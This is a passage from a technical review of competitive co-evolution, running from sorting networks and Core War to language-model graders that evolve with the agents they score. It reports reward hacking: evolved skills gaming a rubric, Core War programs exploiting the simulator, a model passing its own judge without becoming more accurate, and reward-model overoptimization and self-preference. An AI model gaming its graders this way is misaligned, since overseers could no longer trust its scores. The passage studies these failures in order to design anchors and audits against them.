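The test inputs evolved in this experiment, but the rule for judging an output, that the items must be in order, stayed fixed. This rule is safe here because a sorting network can only swap items, so it can't return an empty list as GenProg's sorting program did. A complete check is also possible. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything, so 2^16 = 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a 16-item network works. The evolving tests guided the search, but researchers can verify the final network without them.

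### How co-evolution stalls

In an ideal arms race, better tests force better programs, which force better tests. In later experiments, this process failed in several ways.

**Cycling.** Suppose there are three strategies, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each generation adopts whatever beats the last champion, the search goes around in a circle:

| Generation | Champion | Against the previous champion | Against the champion before that |
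|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | – | – |
| 2 | B | Wins | – |
| 3 | A | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | C | Wins | Loses |
| 5 | B | Wins | Loses |

Co-evolving populations can return to an earlier champion even when every new champion wins its contest. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) evolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players, each defined by its probabilities of choosing the three moves. The best strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. But if one population plays paper slightly too often, the other gains by playing more scissors, and the first then gains by playing more rock. In a typical run, the populations completed this cycle about every 40 generations.

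Similar behavior occurs in more complicated tasks. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), competitive co-evolution most often led populations to repeatedly abandon and rediscover much the same strategies.

**Disengagement** occurs if every parasite beats every host. All the hosts then get the lowest score and all the parasites get the highest, so selection has no differences to act on in either population, and both drift. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) demonstrates this with a deliberately simple game. Each player is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the player with more ones wins. Without selection, mutation would take the hosts to about 50 ones and the parasites, whose mutations are biased towards ones, to about 75.

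The populations improved together for a while, until the parasites got so far ahead that no host could win. In one run, the hosts stayed shut out from about generation 250 to generation 500. Both populations lost much of their earlier progress. Even the parasites got worse, because a parasite with 76 ones won just as easily as one with 95. Progress resumed only when chance mutations brought the two populations close enough to compete again.

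An advantage like this is common at the start of a search, because it is much easier to write a list that a random sorting network will get wrong than to design a network that sorts well. The same thing would happen in an agent search if the tests became so hard that every agent scored zero, since the parent selector would have no score differences to rank agents by.

Sometimes both populations settle into a **mediocre stable state**, where neither plays well but no small change helps. Cartlidge and Bullock produced one with a matching game in which hosts and parasites are strings of 100 bits. Each contest uses either the positions where the parasite has ones or those where it has zeros, and the host wins if it matches at least 30 of them. A host made entirely of ones matches every position in the first kind of contest and none in the second.

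To keep the hosts diverse, the researchers split the reward for beating each parasite among all the hosts that beat it. The hosts divided into two groups, one specializing in ones and the other in zeros. The parasites stayed near 50 ones, because moving either way would have made them easy targets for one of the groups. The competition looked healthy because the hosts won about half their contests, even though each host could handle only half the game. Hosts that could handle both halves were possible, but the search never found them.

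### Why scores cannot show progress

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller drew attention to the measurement problem in the 1990s, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. Suppose the pursuers catch their prey in half of all contests in generation 10 and again in generation 200. The score would be the same whether both sides had improved enormously, cycled through the same strategies, or drifted. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

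A rising score doesn't establish progress, because the opponents may have become worse. Cliff and Miller therefore proposed waiting until the search ends, then testing the best individual from each generation against the best opponent from every earlier generation. If the arms race was real, later individuals should consistently beat older opponents. If the search was cycling, they should beat some generations and lose to others in a regular pattern.

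Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published charts of this kind. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular patchwork that researchers had sometimes taken as evidence of cycling. None had the regular pattern. In their rock-paper-scissors experiments, both irregular cycling and random drift could produce the patchwork, so the chart alone is not enough to distinguish them.

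The replay also takes a lot of computation. A full comparison of 500 generations in two populations requires 250,000 contests. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, cut this to 2,500 by using only every tenth champion, which was enough to show the long-term trends.

A more basic limit is that replays can establish only historical progress, which Simione and Nolfi define as progress against ancient opponents. They distinguish it from local progress, against current opponents, and global progress, against opponents the population has never met. A population might learn to beat everything in its own past and still lose to an outsider, so Miconi and Channon also compared creatures from separate runs. When Simione and Nolfi wrote, they knew of no competitive co-evolution experiment that had shown long-term global progress.

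### Keeping old champions

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a direct remedy for forgetting, the hall of fame:

1. At the end of each generation, save a copy of the best parasite.
2. Test the next generation of hosts against current parasites and against saved ones.
3. Never change the saved copies.

In the rock-paper-scissors table, the fourth champion could no longer win by beating only the third, because it would also have to face the second, which beats it. The hall of fame counteracts cycling by penalizing the loss of old abilities.

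Casas describes two further methods from the same paper. Competitive fitness sharing makes each parasite worth a fixed number of points, split equally among the hosts that beat it. If ten hosts beat a parasite worth one point, each gets 0.1, but if only one host beats it, that host gets the whole point. This protects unusual abilities that an average would hide. Shared sampling saves computation by testing hosts on a small group of parasites with different strengths. It starts with the parasite that won most often in the last generation, then adds parasites that do well against the hosts that beat the first one.

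Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano tested the hall of fame with predator and prey robots. It produced a steadier arms race, in which new robots beat their ancestors' opponents more reliably. But Miconi and Channon report that when Nolfi and Floreano matched these robots against others that had evolved without a hall of fame, the hall-of-fame robots sometimes lost, despite their better record against past opponents. The hall of fame had improved historical progress while reducing global progress.

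Nolfi and Floreano thought this might happen because past opponents gradually outweigh current ones. If a host faces the current champion and every earlier one, the current champion counts for half the score in generation 2 and only 1% in generation 100. A useful response to a new strategy then barely affects the score. Testing also gets slower as the hall of fame grows. Testing against a sample of past champions limits the computation but may miss the one that would have exposed a weakness.

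### Rewarding tests that sometimes lose

The hall of fame does little about disengagement, since a host that loses to every current parasite may also lose to every old one. Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, changes what the parasites are rewarded for. The idea comes from biology, where a parasite that kills its host too quickly may not have time to spread.

Let x be the number of contests a parasite wins, divided by the number won by the best parasite of its generation. Its fitness is then

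f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where λ, the virulence, lies between 0.5 and 1. The formula reaches its maximum of 1 when x equals λ. If λ is 1, winning more is always better. If λ is 0.75, the ideal parasite wins three-quarters as often as the best one.

Suppose the best of four test sets defeats 20 networks:

| Networks defeated | x | Fitness if λ = 1 | Fitness if λ = 0.75 | Fitness if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
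| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

With λ at 0.75, the set that defeats 15 networks has the most offspring. It is still hard, but some networks pass it, so selection can favor the better networks. The method has to act before every parasite wins every contest, because at that point they all have an x of 1 and the formula gives them the same fitness.

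In the counting game, moderate virulence kept the populations engaged for the whole run, and both ended up with more ones than under maximum virulence. In the matching game, λ = 0.5 led to hosts that could handle both halves and broke up the stable balance between the two groups of specialists. These results come from runs that Cartlidge and Bullock chose as typical.

Cartlidge and Bullock ran a more systematic test in their earlier paper, *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002). They evolved sorting networks for 13 items, with 30 runs per setting, and checked the best networks on every possible input. Moderate virulence clearly helped populations of 25, but the advantage shrank at 50 and again at 100. This fits the theory, because a large population is less likely to have every member lose to every opponent, but the experiment did not measure disengagement directly.

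Less virulent parasites may stop pushing the hosts to improve before the hosts are any good, and the populations can then stagnate while remaining engaged. The best λ changes during a run, and in 2003 Cartlidge and Bullock had no automatic way to adjust it. In *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization*, Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011) later used machine learning to tune λ continuously and reported better efficiency than with a fixed setting on sorting networks and maze navigation.

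### Keeping tests that tell programs apart

Averaging test results can discard information a search needs. In the example below, agent A has the highest total, but agent B can do something that A can't.

| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| B | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Pareto co-evolution treats every test as a separate goal. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. If agents A and B both dominate agent C but neither dominates the other, the search keeps both A and B.

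Edwin de Jong and Jordan Pollack asked in 2004 how many tests such a comparison needs. In this example, test 1 is useless because every candidate passes it, and test 4 repeats test 2, so tests 2 and 3 alone give the same verdicts as all four. In *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, De Jong explains that any group of candidates has a limited set of tests that ranks them exactly as all possible tests would.

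The reason is simple for tests with a pass-or-fail result. For each ordered pair of agents, the comparison needs at most one test that the first passes and the second fails. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs, so 90 tests are always enough, even if millions are possible. A search can build up such an archive as it runs:

1. Produce some new agents and new tests.
2. Run the new agents on the archived tests and the new tests.
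3. Add an agent if no archived agent dominates it or matches it on every test.
4. Add any new test that was needed to show that the agent is different.
5. Remove agents that a newcomer dominates, but keep the tests that separated them.

Because the tests remain, an agent that gains a new ability but loses an old one cannot replace another agent. This prevents cycling without letting many similar old champions dominate the score.

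The theorem guarantees that the right tests exist, but the search still has to find them. If the archive grows to hundreds of varied tests, almost every agent passes something that another fails, so few agents dominate any others and selection weakens. In an early application, Jason Noble and Richard Watson evolved Texas Hold'em poker players, treating each opponent as a separate goal. Their players did better than those from an ordinary genetic algorithm, though Casas calls the results unremarkable. Noble and Watson also added a few handwritten poker strategies that never changed. These were not especially strong, but they made it possible to measure every generation against the same opponents.

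### Admitting only tests of suitable difficulty

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley presented in 2019, evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and pairs each course with an agent that trains on it. It periodically makes altered copies of courses whose agents are doing well and tries the existing agents on them. A new course must meet a minimal criterion of being neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, and it gets no reward for defeating them. POET gives priority to the courses least like earlier ones. An agent from one course can also replace another course's agent if it does better there.

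Suppose the criterion requires an agent to cover between 20% and 90% of a course. A course that starts with a gap no agent can cross fails the lower limit, and flat ground fails the upper one. Training can make a difference on the courses that remain. The criterion prevents disengagement when a course enters the population, and no selection pressure pushes courses to become impossible later.

POET produced agents that could cross courses on which direct training from scratch failed. Agents often trained on other courses first, where they learned skills they could not have learned on the difficult one. However, the designers have to choose the limits on difficulty, and a course within them may still teach nothing useful. The criterion also changes as the agents improve. A course of suitable difficulty for strong agents is harder than one for weak agents, but both pass the criterion, so passing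 does not show which is harder. POET could still measure walking ability because the rule for scoring a walk stayed the same on every course.

### Digital Red Queen and its outside opponents

Language models have made it practical to run these experiments on richer programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. In the game, two or more small programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and compete to crash each other. Code and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own.

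The fitness measure rewards surviving and eliminating others. At each time step, the warriors still running share a fixed amount of credit. In a two-warrior battle, a warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 points and the opponent gets 0.5.

The team first evolved warriors against fixed targets, running a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the code. Of the human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But the evolved warriors were specialists, each winning or tying against only 27.9% of the human warriors on average.

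Digital Red Queen (DRQ), their co-evolving version, is a hall of fame in a simple form:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Evolve a new warrior to do as well as possible in a battle with all the earlier champions.
3. Add the winner to the list, leave the older champions unchanged, and repeat.

Within each round, the search sorts warriors by how many parallel threads they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best of each type. When the researchers removed this sorting and kept only one warrior, the search did noticeably worse.

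DRQ's own scores could not show whether the champions were getting better, because every round had different opponents. Kumar and colleagues therefore matched them against 317 human-written warriors and measured the share that each champion beat or tied. The search did not use these results. Over 96 runs with different starting warriors, the average share rose with each round. One of the strongest warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones outright.

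The team also varied how many earlier champions each new warrior had to face. Facing up to ten produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than facing only the latest, which is the clearest measurement of what a memory of old opponents achieves. Performance against the human warriors improved even with one opponent at a time, but those runs still drew on earlier champions, because each round's search started from all of them.

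The experiment is weaker evidence that changing opponents are better than fixed ones. A search against a fixed target lasted one round and used one opponent, while DRQ ran for many rounds and, in its full form, used many opponents. Some of DRQ's advantage may therefore come from longer search and more varied testing. An equally long search against a fixed group of ten human-written warriors would be a fairer comparison.

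The champions also changed less and less over time, and those from separate runs came to behave more alike, although their code remained different. Kumar and colleagues expected some of the slowdown, since each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents. Nolfi and Floreano had worried about this effect. The growing similarity between runs was a surprise, and may mean that Core War favors one general style of play.

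Even with evolving opponents, some of the language model's programs exploited the simulator, for example by making numbers grow extremely large, so the researchers had to modify it. An opponent can expose a weakness in a warrior, but the contest doesn't reward it for exposing a flaw in the rules that both can use.

The remedies therefore solve different problems. Reduced virulence and the minimal criterion keep tests at a useful difficulty, so selection can tell better candidates from worse ones, but they do not stop a population from forgetting. Preventing forgetting requires a record of earlier individuals or tests, such as a hall of fame or a test archive. Showing that the population has improved in any wider sense requires a measure that does not evolve with it. The convincing results all used such a measure, whether an exhaustive check of sorting networks, a count of ones or a set of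 human opponents.

These were favorable cases because the rules of sorting and of Core War determine who has won. When the grader is a language model that co-evolves with the agents, its verdicts can drift, and rerunning an archive of old tests will not expose the drift if the new grader also marks them. The archive therefore has to include trusted verdicts, which is the purpose of an anchor.

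## Graders that improve together with the agents they score

Hillis could let his test inputs evolve and keep the judging rule fixed because it is easy to check whether a list is in order. No such rule exists for market analysis or medical advice. The grader for these tasks is usually a language model with instructions or a rubric (a list of criteria, each worth some points), and a search can rewrite the instructions or rubric just as it rewrites the task agent.

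The main argument for improving the grader along with the agent is that a grader's accuracy depends on the outputs it judges. A weak agent makes obvious errors, while a strong one produces plausible work with errors that are harder to spot. Suppose a grader catches 95% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of an agent's errors are obvious, the grader catches 84% of them. If the agent improves until only 20% of its errors are obvious, the same grader catches 51%.

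Rubrics become outdated in a similar way. *DecoEvo* (Chen, Song et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical rubric that covers accuracy and clarity but omits warnings about when a treatment is unsafe. The rubric can separate good answers from poor ones, but not two clear, accurate answers when only one includes the warning. Writing a complete rubric in advance takes expertise and requires foreseeing every way an agent might fail.

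### From self-rewarding models to editable graders

Early versions of this idea trained the model itself. Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan et al., 2024) had one model write answers, score them and train on its own preferences. Training changed the model's judgment along with its answers, because both came from the same weights, but no step trained the judgment directly.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, by Wu and colleagues (2024), added that step. The model first learned to judge from responses that people had ranked. It then played three roles: an actor that writes several responses, a judge that ranks them, and a meta-judge that compares alternative judgments to produce training data for the judge. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), this method agreed better with GPT-4 and human evaluators than self-rewarding did. The gains slowed in later rounds,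 probably because the model's responses had become less like the human-written ones.

The 2026 systems described here mostly edit prompts, rubrics or code rather than weights. People can read and undo these edits.

### How DUET edits both agents

Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, improve a task agent and a grader in alternation. In the main experiments both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and both usually started with an empty system prompt. Each round has five steps:

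1. Choose a batch of four or eight training tasks.
2. Run the task agent on them and keep its actions and outputs.
3. Have the grader inspect the work and return a score and a written critique. It can use tools, for example to open a spreadsheet and recalculate a total.
4. Have a separate update agent rewrite one of the two prompts, the grader's in odd rounds and the task agent's in even rounds.
5. Limit the size of the edit.

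The choice of tasks favors those whose scores have recently changed. After every task has run twice, each one gets a priority of

average recent change in score + √(c × ln(min(t − 1, τ)) / N),

where t is the round, τ is the number of past rounds that count as recent, N is how many score changes the task had in that window and c is 0.01. With a window of ten rounds, the second term eventually adds 0.15 to a task with one recent change and 0.08 to a task with four. A task that always gets the same score is probably too easy or too hard to teach anything at that stage. A score can also change because the grader did, and such a task may reveal something about the grader.

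The update agent reads the critiques, the outputs and the history of earlier edits, and searches the web for current practice. It is told to check the grader's claims against the work, avoid rules that fit only one task, and leave the prompt alone if the evidence doesn't support a change. The first rewrite of each prompt can include any number of edits, with each continuous block of changed text counting as one edit. After that, the limit falls gradually from four edits to two. If a revision is well over the limit, the update agent gets one chance to cut it back, and DUET rejects the result if it still has more than twice the allowed number of edits.

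These edits use no reference answers or quality labels. By default, however, DUET uses a small labeled validation set, with 3 to 20 tasks, to choose which version of each prompt to return and when to stop searching. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional work with 3 validation tasks, Gao, Pal and colleagues also ran DUET without these labels, stopping after 50 rounds and keeping the final prompts. The task agent did about as well without the labels (53.1%) as with them (52.2%), but the grader's agreement with the reference verdicts was lower, at 74.0% compared with 78.5%.

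On financial research questions, one evolved grader prompt required the grader to look up each important figure in the web pages the agent had read and to recalculate every derived number. An evolved task-agent prompt required the agent to record which retrieved page supported each figure.

### Whether co-evolution beats a fixed grader

The comparison methods, SkillOpt and GEPA, also rewrite the task agent's prompt but never change the grader. In the table, the starting grader is Claude Opus 4.8 with an empty prompt, and the official evaluator is the benchmark's own. The scores are means and standard deviations over three runs on held-out test tasks. They measure rubric points on the finance questions, success in customer-service conversations on τ²-Bench, wins against a human professional's work on GDPval and correct spreadsheets on SpreadsheetBench.

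| Method and grader | Finance | τ²-Bench | GDPval | SpreadsheetBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 92.8 ± 0.6 | 80.3 ± 2.1 | 47.6 ± 3.3 | 72.6 ± 0.7 |
| SkillOpt, starting grader frozen | 94.0 ± 1.4 | 84.7 ± 6.4 | 48.8 ± 4.0 | 81.6 ± 1.1 |
| GEPA, starting grader frozen | 94.4 ± 1.1 | 83.3 ± 5.8 | 50.7 ± 1.6 | 82.8 ± 1.4 |
| DUET, grader co-evolves | 96.5 ± 0.4 | 89.4 ± 2.5 | 52.2 ± 1.8 | 84.7 ± 0.4 |
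| SkillOpt, official evaluator frozen | 95.7 ± 0.4 | 83.9 ± 2.7 | 47.1 ± 2.4 | 83.4 ± 0.4 |
| GEPA, official evaluator frozen | 95.9 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 4.1 | 50.7 ± 2.6 | 83.0 ± 2.0 |
| DUET, official evaluator frozen | 96.0 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 2.7 | 54.9 ± 2.4 | 84.7 ± 1.0 |

DUET with a co-evolving grader scored higher on all four benchmarks than both methods that used the frozen starting grader. But part of that lead comes from how DUET edits the task agent. When all three methods used the official evaluator, DUET also scored highest on every benchmark, although it led by only 0.1 points on the finance questions.

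Comparing the two DUET rows removes this difference between optimizers. Co-evolution scored 0.5 points higher on finance and 3.3 higher on τ²-Bench, 2.7 lower on GDPval, and the same on SpreadsheetBench. With three runs of each, none of these differences is statistically significant. A grader that started with no instructions therefore guided the search about as well as the official evaluator, which is useful for tasks without one. The results do not support the broader claim that a changing grader beats a good fixed one.

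One possible reason a learned grader can match the official evaluator is that it explains what went wrong, while the official verdict on τ²-Bench and SpreadsheetBench is only pass or fail. A useful control would combine the official verdict with critiques from a frozen language model. If that did as well as DUET, the written feedback would explain the result, and the grader would not need to change.

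### Whether the grader improved

To test the graders, Gao, Pal and colleagues collected pairs of outputs in which the official evaluator preferred one. Each grader scored the two outputs separately. It got full credit for scoring the preferred one higher and half credit for a tie, so guessing would earn 50%.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Starting grader | Co-evolved grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 78 | 67.9 ± 1.1 | 75.0 ± 2.9 |
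| τ²-Bench | 25 | 88.7 ± 3.1 | 89.3 ± 2.3 |
| GDPval | 34 | 68.4 ± 1.0 | 78.5 ± 6.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 95 | 71.9 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.9 |

The two larger gains come from deliberately misleading pairs. In the finance pairs the worse answer has more citations, and in the GDPval pairs the worse workbook looks fuller. The co-evolved graders were misled less often by these particular cues, though the GDPval gain is only three or four pairs.

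Tests of DUET's parts, all on the finance questions, give a clearer picture of what the grader needs.

| Version | Task agent's score | Grader's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 92.8 | 67.9 |
| Full DUET | 96.5 | 75.0 |
| Both prompts updated every round | 95.4 | 70.1 |
| Training tasks taken in rotation | 95.9 | 62.7 |
| No limit on edits | 95.7 | 67.2 |
| Only the grader updated | – | 68.8 |

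Training alone barely improved the grader, which fits the idea that a grader needs new kinds of output to learn from. DUET's own optimizer also did worse when it updated only the task agent and kept the starting grader. This second result is the most direct support for co-evolution over a weak fixed grader, though it covers one benchmark.

The two agents' improvements are less closely linked than this suggests. The task agent reached at least 95.4 in every version in the table that updated it, including two in which the grader ended up less accurate than it started. With a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only one of the two agents improved clearly on each benchmark. On τ²-Bench the task agent rose from 83.3% to 89.6% while its grader fell from 74.1% to 73.6%, and on SpreadsheetBench the grader rose from 45.0% to 55.0% while the task agent gained 0.7 points. A critique can be useful even if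 its score is unreliable, so the pair test may miss part of what the grader contributes. Still, most of the task agent's improvement evidently did not depend on a more accurate grader.

### Ten trusted examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Double Ratchet, a system that builds its metric from small detectors, each for one kind of flaw, and evolves the combination. It scores each combination by its agreement with an anchor of ten trusted reference items and with the consensus on unlabeled outputs. A second anchor is kept out of the search and used for auditing. Meanwhile, another loop uses the metric to create, revise and retire the task agent's skills, which are reusable written procedures.

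Across programming, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet kept 88 to 110% of the improvement on held-out tasks that the same skill loop achieved with true answers or, where none existed, the best available rubric. For instance, if true answers would have raised a score from 50% to 60%, keeping 88% of the gain means reaching 58.8%.

When the team removed the anchor-based safeguards, the metric collapsed into a detector that found nothing useful. Agreement among detectors is a weak safeguard by itself, because detectors that never report a flaw always agree with each other.

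Ten items is a small set for a search to reuse. A metric that is right 70% of the time has a 3% chance of scoring all ten correctly, so among 100 unrelated metrics of that quality, about three would look perfect. This makes the unread second anchor important. Even so, the evolved skills gamed the report rubric. An independent judge caught the problem, and adding one detector fixed it. A judge that knew the task then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

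### Grading without any outside feedback

In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use no labels or benchmark scores during the search. Their system works on one task at a time, makes six attempts over three rounds and then starts afresh on the next task. The grader inspects the work itself as well as the agent's account of it. For a budget workbook, the starting grader checked only its labels and headers, while a later version read the cells that held expenses and revenue.

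The system has separate rules for accepting a new grader and a new task agent. The old and new graders examine the same outputs, and a reviewer with fixed instructions compares their reports twice, once in each order. The new grader replaces the old one only if it wins both times. The system accepts a new task agent only if it chooses an output from that agent as the best so far. The model's weights, the task's requirements, and the instructions for choosing outputs and proposing edits also stay fixed.

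The table shows pass rates for business workflows (AutomationBench) and banking conversations (τ³ Banking), and rubric scores for selected GDPval tasks, again with standard deviations over three runs.

| Version | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 ± 1.6 | 35.1 ± 3.1 | 70.8 ± 1.7 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the starting grader | 31.2 ± 2.1 | 40.5 ± 2.6 | 76.8 ± 2.4 |
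| Task agent evolves, grader frozen | 35.4 ± 1.8 | 47.1 ± 2.6 | 81.1 ± 2.4 |
| Both evolve | 37.0 ± 1.9 | 49.5 ± 2.1 | 82.4 ± 1.4 |
| A different search, guided by benchmark scores | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 56.4 ± 1.6 | 83.6 ± 1.9 |

Evolving the grader added 1.6, 2.4 and 1.3 points. These gains are between about a tenth and a sixth of the total improvement over a single attempt, and similar in size to the variation between runs. Using benchmark scores added more points on the first two task sets, but the last row overstates their benefit because that search chose its final outputs using the same scores that were used to measure its success.

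A separate test gives better evidence that the grader improved. Lin and colleagues had the starting and final graders choose from the same six AutomationBench outputs for each task, so only better judgment can explain a difference in their results. The final graders' choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often.

The grader still made mistakes that the reviewer did not catch. In one finance task, the grader mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output. Of the accepted changes to the task agent that had a measurable effect, about 22% made the output worse. Errors have little time to build up in this system because everything resets after three rounds.

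### How an unanchored pair can drift

When an agent and its grader evolve together, a rising score can mean that the agent has improved or that the grader's criteria have become easier to meet. Suppose a medical rubric gives 3 points for accuracy, 2 for clarity and 5 for safety warnings. An answer that is accurate and clear but has no warnings scores 50%. If an edit to the rubric deletes the warnings criterion, the same answer scores 100%.

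Chen, Song and colleagues measured what happens when a search accepts such edits. They evolved one document of advice for the task agent and another for a rubric writer, which writes a new rubric for each question. In one version, they kept a change to the rubric writer if it raised the current agent's score. Fixed official graders then scored the agents on five benchmarks, with three language models. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks and five runs.

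| Treatment of the rubric writer | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization of either document | 61.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| Frozen | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Changes accepted if the agent's score rises | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Changes accepted after separate audits | 64.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

Accepting changes based on the agent's score did worse than freezing the rubric writer in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and worse than no optimization in seven of them. On health questions, the agent's official score rose and then fell, while its score under its own rubrics stayed high. With GPT-4o, the final rubrics also overlapped less with the official ones than the frozen writer's rubrics did. The average loss was only about one point, but a longer search would have had more opportunities to weaken the grading standard.

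DecoEvo, in the last row, never rewards a rubric for giving high scores. One auditor reads the question and the rubric, without any answers, and looks for missing requirements. Another compares two answers with nearly equal scores and decides which is better before it sees the rubric. A change to the rubric must improve the result of at least one audit on held-out questions without making the other noticeably worse. DUET also avoids the direct incentive toward leniency, because it never accepts a new grader for raising the agent's score.

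The audits do not remove errors that the agent and the grader share. In DecoEvo, DUET and Verify by Doing, the same language model does the work and judges it. If the model gets a tax rule wrong, the agent may misapply it and the grader may approve the result. Comparing the answers in both orders, or asking the model again, would not expose the mistake.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a model that learned to pass its own grading without becoming more accurate. A small Qwen model trained on school mathematics problems without reference answers, using its own verdicts as the reward. The share of its answers that passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. By the end, the judge must have been passing at least 92% of the wrong answers. When the model was instead rewarded for matching the correct answer, accuracy rose by about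 3 points and the judge's pass rate barely moved. The effect was weaker with a Llama model whose judge was stricter from the start. Judges from outside the training loop also accepted wrong answers, so using a different model as the grader does not fully solve the problem.

**Self-preference**, a tendency to favor outputs from one's own model, makes these problems worse. It is hard to measure because a model's answers may deserve their high scores. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) therefore compares each judge with human labels and with six unrelated judges. Suppose people prefer a model's answers in 50% of comparisons, its own judge in 60% and the unrelated judges in 54%. The model's own judge is 10 points above the human figure, but the unrelated judges are 4 points above it too. Those 4 points reflect a preference shared by language models, so self-preference accounts for the other 6. The measure was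 positive for most of the benchmark's pairs of judge and related model. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), an evolved reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones.

Self-preference could reinforce itself when a grader and its agents evolve together. The grader rewards a familiar style, the search keeps agents that write in it, and the next grader learns from examples in which good work and that style nearly always occur together. The cycling and disengagement that affected Hillis's successors could also happen here.

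### What retraining a reward model does

Of the ways to update a learned grader, iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has been studied the longest. Developers collect new human preferences on the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and train the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to provide the preferences, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in their 2022 experiments.

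Retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization. After the first round, a model that had moved far from its starting point got negative gold scores, although its own reward model still rated it highly. In later rounds, the two reward models agreed more closely, and gold scores stayed positive at similar distances from the starting point. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

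The best version trained each new reward model on the preferences from every round so far. Training only on the latest round's preferences worked less well, much as a co-evolving population does worse without a record of old opponents. Averaging several generations of reward models was no better than using the latest one, at least when the reward models were small.

The starting point for each round also mattered, and returning to the original language model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's model instead, the language model exploited its reward model again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Improving the grader does not by itself repair an agent already damaged by training against a worse one. An archive search is partly protected because it can return to an older agent.

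The same gold model supplied the labels in every round, so the loop always had a fixed standard. The experiment is good evidence for retraining a grader on fresh, trustworthy labels, but it cannot show what would happen if the grader produced its own new labels.

### Letting only part of the grader change

Some systems keep part of the grader fixed while the rest changes. *AMARIS* (2026) has a set of criteria that never changes and an adaptive set that becomes more demanding when scores no longer differ much between answers. *Elmes* (2026) saves a few questions and answers after the first round and scores them again with each later metric. Because the answers are the same, a large change in their scores must come from the metric. The new metric may still be better, so someone has to compare the old and new scores with trusted judgments.

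Another option is to let the changing grader diagnose problems without letting it choose which agents to keep. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, in which a language model turns recurring failures into criteria and stops using them once the failures end. The ten most informative criteria guide the next changes to the harness. The system keeps a change only if it raises the benchmark's fixed score on separate validation tasks by more than 5 points. Averaged over five kinds of held-out task, RuHarness scored 53.7% with a Qwen model, compared with 44.2% for the starting agent and 49.2% for the best rival method. With a GLM model, it scored 38.0%, compared with 24.5% and 32.7%.

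*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation for agents that follow written procedures. An evolving rubric judges whether the agent chose and followed the right procedure, and a separate program checks the final result. The system accepts a rubric change only if it works better on runs that the proposing model has not seen, and no change may remove an essential step. The share of human-identified key points that the rubrics covered rose from 71.6% to 83.7%.

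Both systems need a reliable final check to begin with, and open-ended tasks often have none.

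## Replacing the grader only at checkpoints, against a fixed reference set

Many open-ended tasks that lack a reliable final check have labelled examples of good judgment. No program can tell whether a new research paper deserves publication, but conferences have accepted or rejected thousands of earlier ones. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues use such examples as an anchor for deciding when to replace a grader. Graders in their system (RQGM) evolve along with the agents they score, but the grader in use can change only at scheduled checkpoints, and only if a challenger does better on the anchor examples.

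### How the grader changes

The RQGM takes its search method from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, including how it chooses parents based on their descendants' results. Each entry in its archive is a workspace containing several agents. In the paper-writing experiment, the agents are a writer that turns a title and abstract into a paper, a reviewer that accepts or rejects papers, and a meta agent that can edit the whole workspace.

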